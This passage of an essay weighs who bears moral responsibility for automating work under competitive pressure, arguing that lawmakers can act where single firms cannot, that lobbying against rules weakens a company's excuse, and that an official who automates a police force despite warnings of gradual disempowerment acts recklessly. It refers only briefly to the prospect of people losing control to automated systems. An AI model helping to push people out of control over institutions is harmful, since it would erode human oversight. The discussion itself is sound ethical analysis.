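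Competition is a better excuse for some of these choices than for others. The owner of a small bookkeeping firm who refuses to automate will probably lose her clients and change nothing, because her competitors will automate anyway. Lawmakers can do much more, because they can make one rule for all the firms.

A company that lobbies against such a rule also has a weaker excuse for automating. It can say that its rivals would otherwise undercut it, but a rule that bound all of them would remove that reason. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI companies already have an incentive to oppose some regulation for the sake of future profits. A company that uses its influence to keep this competition going is partly responsible for the pressure it complains about, unless it has some other good objection to the rule.

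Responsibility also depends on what people can foresee. On 19 October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* reported that researchers think the time to prepare for gradual disempowerment is now. An official who reads such warnings and then automates a police force, without planning how people could take back control, may wish nobody harm and hope that nothing goes wrong. Of the grades of guilt in criminal law, recklessness still comes closest to describing the official's conduct.
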